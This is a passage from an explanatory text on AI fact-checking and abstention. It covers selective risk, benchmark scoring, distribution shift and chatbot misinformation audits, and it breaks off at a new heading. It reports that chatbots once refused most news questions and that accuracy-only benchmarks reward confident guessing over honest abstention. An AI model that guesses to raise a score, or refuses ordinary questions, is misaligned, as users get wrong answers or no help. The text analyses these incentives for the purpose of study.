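As Terven and colleagues point out, conformal abstention controls the probability that a claim receives a wrong answer, which is different from selective risk, the error rate among the answers released. A system that gives verdicts on 10 claims in 100 and gets 5 of them wrong meets a 5% limit on that probability, although half its verdicts are wrong. The simple version doesn't work directly for selective risk because it needs a quantity that never rises as the threshold goes up. The number of wrong verdicts meets that condition, but selective risk doesn't. In the earlier ten-claim example, selective risk rose from 14% to 20% when the system cut its coverage from 70% to 50%.

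### Two models on the same questions

Public tests of language models usually report only one point on the trade-off curve for each model. Hendrickx and colleagues describe three designs, in which the part of a system that decides whether to decline comes before the predictor, checks its output or forms a single model with it. A chatbot that writes either an answer or "I don't know" has the third design. It has no separate threshold for a tester to adjust, so a test measures it at only one level of coverage.

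AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this sort from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Models answer factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, without search tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if confident and to treat declining as better than being wrong. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

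The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the penalty L is 1. This discourages blind guessing on this test, though it doesn't on true/false claims. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested when the test appeared in 2025. Scores have risen a great deal since then.

The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 68% of answers correct and a net score of 46. It must therefore have been wrong on about 22% of questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a "hallucination rate" of 11%, meaning that its wrong answers made up 11% of all the questions it didn't get right. If c is its percentage of correct answers, then

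c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54,

which makes c about 58.6 and the percentage of wrong answers about 4.6. The other rows follow from these figures.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Coverage | 90% | 63% |
| Selective risk | 24% | 7% |
| Score at L = 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Score at L = 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score at L = 3 | 2 | 45 |

If errors carry no penalty (L = 0), Fable scores higher than Carbon because it gives more correct answers. Carbon overtakes it once L passes about 0.54. At L = 3, the penalty for Fable's wrong answers cancels nearly all the credit for its right ones, so it scores little better than a model that never answers.

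These coverage figures leave out partly correct answers, which score 0 like abstentions, but this probably makes little difference. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable attempted 93.4% of the questions, and its correct and wrong answers together came to about 91%. Both companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compares on other tests.

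Rescoring also treats each model's behaviour as fixed, although Fable might have declined more often if the prompt had described a harsher penalty. To match Carbon's coverage and selective risk, Fable would have had to withhold about 17 of every 22 wrong answers and about 9 of every 68 right ones. It is unknown whether Fable's confidence ranks its answers well enough to do this, because the test gives only one point on its risk-coverage curve.

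Comparing the model with its older version also shows how an average can hide the risk of the last few answers. Claude Fable 5 answered 65.4% of the questions correctly, and Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% correctly. Their hallucination rates, 63.6% and 72.6%, imply that the share of wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8%. Correct and wrong answers therefore each rose by about 1.8 points. Selective risk rose by about one percentage point, but only half of the net increase in answers was correct, so the two models' net scores were level at L = 1. At L = 3, the extra answers would have lowered the score by 3.6 points.

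Even at a fixed penalty, models with nearly equal scores can differ widely in how often they are right and wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports net scores on the older version of 42 for Argon and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon got 50% of the questions right and about 8% wrong, while Astra got 63% right and about 20% wrong. A student who checks the answers against a textbook might prefer Astra, but a clerk who copies them into official records would be better off with Argon.

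### What the "hallucination rate" measures

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, though many readers would take it to mean the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, but about 7% of the answers it gave were wrong, and it answered about 5% of all questions wrongly. The gap is larger for Fable. Out of every 100 questions, it failed to get 32 right and gave wrong answers to 22 of those, so its hallucination rate was about 69%, but only 24% of its answers were wrong.

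*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes this mistake when it defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These figures can't both be true under that definition, because a model that gets 54% right can get at most 46% wrong. The model actually answered about 40% of all questions incorrectly, which fits its net score of 13.

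*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) treats 4.2% as a minimum error rate for businesses that use the model. Artificial Analysis listed 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. But even if 4.2% were Carbon's figure, the model would have answered less than 2% of the test questions wrongly. A business's error rate would depend on how hard its own questions were.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has a hallucination rate of 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it has 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 declined. It makes as many mistakes as before, and its selective risk falls from 17% to 11%, but its hallucination rate rises to 10/20, or 50%.

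Conversely, a model that knows little can have a low hallucination rate even though most of the answers it gives are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates in 2025, at 26%, and Jackson and colleagues placed it among the more reliable models. But it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, so a definite answer from it was more likely to be wrong than right. The hallucination rate measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer. This is useful to a developer who plans to send declined questions to a search tool, but selective risk is the better guide for a user deciding whether to believe an answer.

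Artificial Analysis also includes the test in a broader index of model ability, where accuracy counts for 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that declined every question would earn the full 5 points for avoiding hallucinations, and one that answered every question and got half right would also earn 5, all for accuracy.

### When abstention falls unevenly

Selective risk can fall overall while results get worse for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. As the classifiers abstained more, accuracy often improved less for the groups that already had the lowest accuracy, and for some groups it fell.

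The effect of a higher confidence threshold on a group's accuracy depends on how the group's margins are distributed. The size of a margin is the system's confidence in a verdict, and the margin is positive if the verdict is right and negative if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes the verdicts with margins close to zero. If most of a group's margins are well above zero, the verdicts that remain are nearly all right. If most are below zero, the system is more often confidently wrong than confidently right, and a higher threshold removes right verdicts at a faster rate than wrong ones.

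The next table calculates this for three groups. Their margins follow bell curves of the same width, centred at 1, 0.25 and −0.25 standard deviations. The threshold removes every verdict whose margin is within 1 standard deviation of zero.

| Group | Accuracy when all claims get verdicts | Coverage with the threshold | Accuracy with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| B | 60% | 33% | 68% |
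| C | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Groups A and B both benefit, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. Group C gets fewer verdicts, and a larger share of them are wrong. If 90% of claims came from group A and 10% from group C, overall selective risk would fall from 20% to 9%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would see a large improvement. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric distributions of this general shape, accuracy rises or falls depending on whether it starts above or below 50%.

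A misleading cue can push accuracy on true/false claims below 50%. A fact-checking system that has learned to associate amateur websites with false claims might confidently reject most true claims from small towns whose only news source is a volunteer's blog. A higher confidence threshold would not filter out those rejections. AA-Omniscience doesn't test for this, but it shows that overall scores conceal differences between subjects. In 2025, models from three different companies led in its six fields.

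One remedy is to improve the verdicts before adding the option to abstain. Jones and colleagues trained models to do well on the group they performed worst on, so that accuracy was similar across groups when the models ruled on every case. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, instead trained models so that a given confidence score means the same chance of being right in every group. They proved that under this condition abstaining more improves results for all groups.

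Schreuder and Chzhen's *Classification with Abstention but without Disparities* (2021) presents a method for adjusting an existing classifier so that it abstains at a set rate in each group and gives the groups positive results at equal rates. Equal positive rates make sense when people compete for something like a loan. They suit factual claims less well, because whether a claim is true doesn't depend on how many other claims from the same group are true.

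Equal coverage is also a doubtful goal for fact-checking. If Ashcombe publishes few records and a nearby city publishes everything, a system should decline to rule on claims about Ashcombe more often. Giving the town's residents more verdicts without more evidence would give them more errors. But declining also does harm, and most of it would fall on those residents. To reduce that harm, the council could publish its accounts, or the system's operator could send more of the Ashcombe claims to people who can inspect the records.

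A developer can check whether the system's verdicts are reliable enough for each group by measuring selective risk separately, but this takes far more data than an overall check. Suppose a group supplies 2% of the held-out claims and the system gives verdicts on a third of them. To show with 95% confidence that the group's selective risk is below 5%, the developer would need almost 9,000 held-out claims in total, even if the system made no mistakes on the group.

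## What happens when claims differ from those the system was tested on

A held-out test measures how reliable a system is on claims like the ones in the test. Once the system is in use, the claims change as an election brings rumours about new candidates, a budget alters tax rates, and people ask about their own towns. **Distribution shift** is any difference between the claims developers used to train or test a system and those it is given in use. Developers can get guarantees on selective risk from held-out claims, but these guarantees no longer apply once the claims have shifted.

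A change in the claims can greatly lower the system's score. Suppose the error penalty L is 9, so the confidence threshold is 0.9. In testing, 95% of the verdicts above the threshold are correct, and the average score per verdict is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. After the claims change, only 70% of verdicts with the same confidence are correct. The average falls to 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0, while declining would have scored 0.

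A shift can cancel the benefit of the system's verdicts without affecting most claims. If a share s of the verdicts concern shifted claims, the average score is 0.5 − 2.5s, which falls to 0 when s is 0.2, or one verdict in five. This loss doesn't show up in the confidence figures.

### Three kinds of shift

The topic of the claims can change, as when a developer tests a fact-checking system on health claims and residents of Ashcombe then use it to check claims about their council. Researchers call this covariate shift if the mix of claims changes but a given claim, with given evidence, is as likely to be true as before. The system's confidence can stay high because it applies patterns from the old topic to the new one. If health claims with exact figures were usually true, the system may be just as confident about a rumour that the council paid a contractor £48,210, because its training never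 penalised it for trusting exact figures in claims about councils.

The share of true claims can also change, which researchers call label shift. Suppose a developer tests a system on equal numbers of true and false claims, and the system is 95% confident that a particular claim is true. Because the starting odds are even, the evidence is 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If only one claim in ten is true in use, the starting odds are 9 to 1 against, so the combined odds that the claim is true are 19 to 9, a probability of 0.68. At L = 9, a "true" verdict with a stated confidence of 0.95 then loses about 2.2 on average. "False" verdicts become more reliable, and those with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right 99.4% of the time. The system's stated confidence stays the same in both cases because it depends only on the claim and the evidence, which don't include the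 new share.

Finally, facts can change after training, which researchers call concept shift. When the British consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots about tracing lost pensions, ChatGPT recommended the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. A model trained on years of web pages recommending the service is likely to be confident in that answer and will repeat it when asked again, as it does with a popular misconception. Questions about changed facts are also harder to spot than questions on unfamiliar topics, because they look like questions the model used to get right.

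These shifts often happen together. After an election, users ask about new people, more of the claims in circulation may be false, and the answer to "who is the mayor?" has changed.

### The first experiments

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on confidence in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them on photographs distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. The distortions did not change the correct labels. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, meaning that the classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

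One method they tested was temperature scaling, the division of logits that Kumaran and colleagues later used on GPT-4o. It gave good calibration on undistorted photographs, but the calibration error rose significantly as the distortion grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best under severe distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

The method that works best on familiar data can be the wrong choice for unfamiliar data. In a test on handwritten digits, the method with the lowest accuracy on upright digits gave by far the best probabilities on heavily rotated or shifted ones. When given pictures that contained no digit, most of the methods still identified one with high confidence.

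Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied the same problem in a system that could decline to answer, in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The test questions all had answers. Half came from the same collection as the training questions, and half came from a different one, such as a set of trivia or news questions.

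The model's probabilities were reasonable on familiar questions but too high on unfamiliar ones, so the system didn't decline enough of those. The researchers then trained a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained one version only on familiar questions, and another on familiar questions plus unfamiliar ones from a collection that wasn't used in the test. The table shows how many questions each method could answer at a given accuracy.

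| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48% | 21% |
| Calibrator, familiar questions only | 54% | 27% |
| Calibrator, familiar and unfamiliar questions | 56% | 29% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 75% | 67% |

Most of the improvement came from having a calibrator at all, and the unfamiliar questions added only two or three points. All the methods fell far short of a perfect ranking. The figures are also better than a developer could expect in practice, because finding the threshold that gives exactly 80% accuracy requires the answers to the test questions. A developer who set the threshold on familiar questions alone would have got lower accuracy than intended.

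The experiment also shows why a shift in the claims is harder to correct than uniform overconfidence, which doesn't change how verdicts rank by confidence. Suppose verdicts on familiar claims with a stated confidence of 0.85 are right 85% of the time, while verdicts on unfamiliar claims with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right 70% of the time. When the two are mixed, the less accurate verdicts rank higher, so no single confidence threshold can keep the familiar claims and drop the unfamiliar ones.

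Current language models are trained on text about nearly every topic, so few topics are wholly new to them. But a change in the evidence they receive can have an effect similar to that of a new topic, as it did when Pavlíček and colleagues gave their fact-checking system all of Wikipedia to search.

### Remedies and what they assume

The most direct remedy is to label some recent claims and recalibrate the system on them. A developer needs few labels to notice a large drop in accuracy. Suppose they check 20 recent verdicts every week and investigate if four or more are wrong. They will investigate in about 1.6% of weeks if the system is still 95% accurate, and in 89% of weeks if its accuracy has fallen to 70%. Recalibrating takes many more labels, because the developer has to measure accuracy at each level of confidence.

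The sample should include claims that the system declined to rule on. In the example where only one claim in ten was true, the system's "false" verdicts became more reliable, so it was withholding some that it should have given. A developer who checked only the released verdicts would miss this.

Recalibration relies on the next claims resembling the newly labelled ones. This is reasonable for a system that checks invoices but doubtful for one that checks news, because people are asking about different rumours by the time fact-checkers have settled this week's.

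If only the share of true claims has changed, a developer can correct for it without new labels. Suppose that in testing, the system leaned towards "true" on 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. In use, it leans towards "true" on 27% of all claims. If π is the new share of true claims, then

0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.27,

which makes π 0.1. The developer can then put the new starting odds in place of the old ones. For a system tested on equal numbers of true and false claims, with L = 9, a "true" verdict now needs an original confidence of about 0.988, while a "false" verdict needs only 0.5. The correction assumes that true claims, and false ones, look the same to the system as they did in testing. It fails if the new false claims come with more convincing forgeries.

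Another approach is to detect unfamiliar claims and decline to rule on them. This assumes that unfamiliar claims look different and that the system does badly on them. Kamath and colleagues consider it too cautious, since models often answer a fair share of unfamiliar questions correctly. Whether declining is better depends on L, the penalty for a wrong ruling. If a system is right about 70% of unfamiliar claims, declining them all forgoes a gain of 0.4 per claim at L = 1 but avoids a loss of 2.0 per claim at L = 9. Some detectors, as Ovadia and colleagues point out, also need examples of unfamiliar inputs to train on, so the developer has to guess what the unfamiliar claims will be like. Such detectors also wouldn't flag the question about lost pensions, because it was familiar.

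Conformal methods, which use held-out claims to set a limit on errors, can also allow for a change of topic. Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, worked out how to do this by giving each held-out case a weight:

w(x) = (how common cases like x are in use) / (how common they were in the held-out set).

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 held-out claims are about health and 100 are about councils, but users ask about the two equally often. Each council claim gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each health claim gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. At some threshold, the system gives wrong verdicts on 2% of the health claims and 20% of the council claims. The unweighted error rate is 3.8%, which is within a 5% limit. The weighted rate is 11%, so the developer needs a stricter threshold.

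The developer can estimate the weights without knowing whether the new claims are true, by training a classifier to tell new claims from held-out ones. But weighting makes the result less certain, because it relies heavily on the 100 council claims. A common rule of thumb divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. By that rule, the 1,000 weighted claims give only about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones.

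The method assumes that the chance of a correct verdict on a given kind of claim hasn't changed since the test. If the council had changed its accounting rules since then, the 20% would be out of date and the weights would not correct it. The method also needs held-out claims of every kind that users ask about. If the held-out set contained no council claims, there would be none to give more weight to.

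A system can lower its confidence in changeable facts as its information ages. Suppose a certain kind of fact, such as who runs a department, has a 10% chance of changing each year, and a model's training data are 18 months old. The chance that the fact still holds is 0.9^1.5, or about 0.85. A model that was 99% sure of the fact at the time should now be about 85% sure, which is enough for a verdict at L = 3 but not at L = 9. A reliable page from last month would raise the figure to about 98%. This method assumes the designer can estimate how often such facts change, which is easier for annual tax rates than for wars.

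### Why no method works for every shift

Each of these remedies unavoidably relies on something staying the same or on new labels. Suppose someone asks whether Ashcombe's library opens on Sundays, and everything available to the system suggests that it does. The hours may be the same as last year, or the council may have ended Sunday opening this morning without telling anyone. The system receives the same information in both cases, so it must give the same response with the same confidence. Whether it answers "true" or "false", it will be wrong in one of them.

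If new claims can differ from the test claims in any way at all, only a system that never gives a verdict can be guaranteed to keep its selective risk (the share of its verdicts that are wrong) below 100%. If a system rules on any claims, the mix of claims it receives could shift so that every verdict it gives is wrong.

The argument doesn't apply to claims whose truth follows from the information supplied, such as 17 × 23 = 391. The remedies are also still useful, since most weeks are not like that one. But any promise of reliability under shift depends on an assumption about which shifts can happen, and a developer who makes the promise should state that assumption. The alternative is to get information that differs between the two versions. Someone could telephone the library, or the system could search for a notice that the council published this morning.

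### How chatbots handle changing facts

Public tests measure how often current chatbots fail on recent or changed facts. These tests generally count right and wrong answers without recording the chatbot's confidence, so they don't measure calibration.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested leading chatbots in 2026 by asking them the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID, and staff marked the answers by hand. Full Fact's report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current or failed to reflect a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. "Prescriptions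 are free" is true in Wales but not for many adults in England, so the correct verdict can depend on where the user is as well as on the date.

Repeating the same questions daily over several weeks can show that a fact, or the evidence a chatbot found for it, has changed. Sampling ten answers in one afternoon can't show this, and all ten may rest on the same outdated page.

The European Broadcasting Union found similar problems on a larger scale when journalists assessed more than 3,000 chatbot answers about news. In its report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information.

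NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has tested whether chatbots repeat false claims that are circulating in the news. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares results from August 2024 with those from August 2025, by which time chatbots had adopted live web search. The share of prompts that received no response fell from 31% to 0%, while the share that received an answer repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. A NewsGuard press release (2025) counts both as failures. Together they fell from 49% to 35%, so the share of correct answers rose from 51% to 65%. The last four rows of the table follow from these figures.

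| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| No response | 31% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 26% | 35% |
| Score per 100 prompts at L = 0 | 51 | 65 |
| Score per 100 prompts at L = 1 | 33 | 30 |
| Score per 100 prompts at L = 3 | −3 | −40 |

The chatbots' later results are better than their earlier ones if the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is below about 0.82, and worse if it is higher. Of the 31 percentage points of extra answers, only 14 were correct.

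Web search probably doesn't explain the whole change. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that most chatbots in 2024 had been trained to decline most questions about news and politics. Many of the missing responses were probably refusals, not abstentions. Axios also reports that Gemini's share of false answers rose from 7% to 17%, but Claude's was the same in both years, so answering every prompt didn't have to lead to more errors.

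The results also vary widely from month to month. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, gave no response 5% of the time and were correct 75% of the time. At L = 1, that is a score of 55, compared with 30 one month later. This monthly change is much larger than the yearly one, so comparing two Augusts gives weak evidence of a trend.

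Chatbots did better in a newer test. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true, and put all 30 to six chatbots with web access. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russian shelling had damaged. All the chatbots that received this question rejected its premise. Overall, the chatbots rejected the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

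A 75% success rate scores 0 at L = 3 if all the remaining answers count as wrong. Counting them all as wrong is a little harsh, because NPR's failures included muddled answers as well as those that repeated the story. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

The test also had no category for justified abstention. Only answers that reached the correct conclusion succeeded, so "I can't tell" would have counted against a chatbot. That is fair for these stories, which NewsGuard had already established were false, but it would be unfair for a rumour that nobody had yet investigated. Because every story was false, a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%. Neither this test nor NewsGuard's audits measured how often chatbots reject recent claims that are true, so their results can't be applied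 to a mixture of true and false claims.

### What live search cures and what it adds

Search lets a system give the right answer about something that happened or changed after its training, if someone has published reliable information about it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models' accuracy differed substantially between tasks they did with web search and tasks they did from training data alone.

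Another trial by Full Fact shows how much AI answers depend on what is online. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim they were checking to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, just before publishing their article and again afterwards. They identified 39 major errors in five months, but the error rate is unknown because the total number of answers is missing. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model wrongly said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window was real, and all three gave the correct answer after the fact check appeared.

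Publication didn't always help. Two Gemini models continued to identify a fake picture of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real. Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani but introduced another, that he was not the mayor of New York. That claim had been true until January 2026, so a system with new evidence about one part of an answer can still rely on an outdated fact for another.

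Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer channels, which differ from the products most people use, and Google added that the models were out of date. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images. If a model couldn't open a link, it had no evidence about the picture and should have declined to say whether it was real.

Search also exposes a system to unreliable sources, and Lawfare, a site about law and security, notes that even a handful of them can shape an answer on subjects with little mainstream coverage. When NewsGuard asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false claim of eight million signatures and cited AmigoNews.net. A French government agency had identified that site as one of 13 fake news sites run by employees of Chinese state media. When NPR asked how many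 people had signed what was apparently the same petition, ChatGPT, which could also search, replied that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data.

Propagandists can make shift harder to manage by choosing subjects that reliable outlets haven't covered and filling the gap. Tests on held-out claims don't account for such deliberate differences between old and new evidence, and a calibration figure from last month may not apply to today's web. The language of the question also matters because it affects which sources are relevant. NPR cites research in *Nature* that found models were more positive about China's government when people asked in Chinese than in English. NPR's own test was only in English.

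An answer may also cite a source that doesn't support it. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries lacked support in the cited pages, according to NPR. A system that counts citations as evidence needs to check that the sources contain what it attributes to them.

In one answer in NPR's test, Meta AI gave a good reason to decline, but not until the sixth paragraph. NPR had asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The real source was a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI later added that it couldn't find any confirmation from the French or Ukrainian governments. If it had begun with that and said it couldn't confirm the story, a reader would have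 learned at once how little evidence there was.

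## How training and scoring reward confident guesses

Chatbots in these tests often answered when they had no good evidence. One explanation is that developers train and score models in ways that reward guessing. Pretraining teaches a model to produce plausible text, post-training reinforces answers that score well, and many of the tests that developers use to compare models score "I can't tell" the same as a mistake. The evidence is much better for some parts of this explanation than for others.

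### Errors from predicting text

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that a model that learns to predict text well during pretraining will produce some false statements even if its training text contains none.

The proof compares two tasks. One is to generate a valid response. The other is to judge whether a given response is valid, when half the responses come from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the second task: it judges a response valid if it gives that response a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

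error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid responses and δ measures one kind of miscalibration.

Suppose a model is asked for a person's birthday and has no information about it. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so it judges every date invalid, including the correct one. The correct date makes up half of the judging task, so the error rate there is 0.5. With δ at 0, the theorem then implies an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, when the model generates an answer. A blind guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

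The 2 in the formula comes from the half-and-half mix. If the model classifies a wrong date as valid, it must give that date a probability above 1/364. The date makes up only 1/728 of the judging task, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. Classifying valid responses as errors also leads to false statements. A calibrated model generates responses below the cut-off as often as the training text contains them. The valid responses below the cut-off have a total probability of at most V/E, so the rest must be errors.

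δ is the difference between how often the training text contains a response that the model rates above the cut-off and how often the model generates one. A small δ is a weaker requirement than calibration of a model's confidence, since a model that treats every text as equally likely also has a δ of 0. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that generated these responses too often or too rarely could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities.

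A model can avoid errors without contradicting the theorem. Suppose the training text gives the birthday 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. It gives that reply 100% of the time instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9, and subtracting it brings the lower limit below zero. The theorem applies to calibrated pretrained models, but the models people use have been through post-training, which can remove errors by making a model a worse predictor of its training text.

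This result is also of little use for bare true/false verdicts. A claim has one right verdict and one wrong one, so V/E is 1, and even a judging error rate of 0.5 gives a lower limit of 0. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain. With two choices, the model's error rate is at least the lowest judging error rate that any model of the same design could reach.

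### Facts that appear only once

A second theorem estimates how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but counting them helps estimate how many birthdays the text leaves out, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday mentions in the text are of birthdays that appear only once, about a fifth of new birthday questions will probably be about people whose birthdays are not in the text, and the model's guesses about those will nearly all be wrong.

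In full, the lower limit is

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once and N is the number of examples. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third term matters unless N is large. If s is 20% and δ is 0, the limit is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. With enough examples, no theorem could raise the limit much above s, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is no higher than about s.

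The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors, though it may contain abstentions.
- Questions in use come from the same source as those in training.
- Each fact is random and independent of the others, and there is only one way to write it.

Real training text violates all of these assumptions. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes, when a fact has several wordings, or when users ask different questions. Patterns in the text can reduce errors. For example, a model that has learned that English council elections usually fall on the first Thursday in May can work out an election date it has never seen.

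The theory fits some cases well. National capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues name notes of town meetings as a likely source of facts that appear only once, and most of what a model could learn about Ashcombe's invoices would be facts of this kind. The theory fits academic references less well. Most publications appear in several places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because models store the information poorly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but it means that rare facts can't explain all hallucinations.

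### Why an accuracy score never favours declining

Many tests give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On such a test, declining is never the best choice. The proof has four steps:

1. The average score from giving an answer equals the probability that the answer is correct.
2. At least one of the possible answers is correct, so their probabilities add up to at least 1.
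3. If there are n possible answers, the likeliest therefore has a probability of at least 1/n.
4. This is above 0, which is what declining scores.

The result is the threshold rule with an error penalty, L, of 0. It requires only that the grader accept some answer to the question, regardless of how well calibrated the system is.

Suppose two systems each judge 100 true/false claims, and the evidence settles only 60 of them. The first system gives 60 correct verdicts and declines the rest, so its accuracy is 60%. The second gets the same 60 right, guesses on the other 40 and gets half of those right, so its accuracy is 80%. The second system ranks higher even though it gave 20 wrong verdicts and the first gave none.

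### Which tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four prominent leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave virtually no credit for "I don't know". They included the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and SWE-bench, in which models try to fix software faults. In the tenth, WildBench, another model grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an invented answer could still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

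The survey covers the tests that attract the most attention, not a random sample. The organisation behind one of the leaderboards also runs a test in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, but that test isn't on the leaderboard included in the survey. Some newer tests, such as AA-Omniscience, take off marks for errors.

Two OpenAI models from 2025, both tested on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, show how misleading accuracy can be. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

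| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Selective risk | 57% | 79% |
| Score per 100 questions at L = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |

In the first test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When told in the question that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was therefore less accurate in the first test because it declined to answer some questions, not because it knew less.

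Accuracy scores can also discourage developers from adopting a remedy for confident guessing. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple check on four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, compared its two replies, and declined to answer if they disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Score at L = 1 without check | Score at L = 1 with check |
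|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The check raised every model's score at L = 1 but lowered its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

### What human raters prefer

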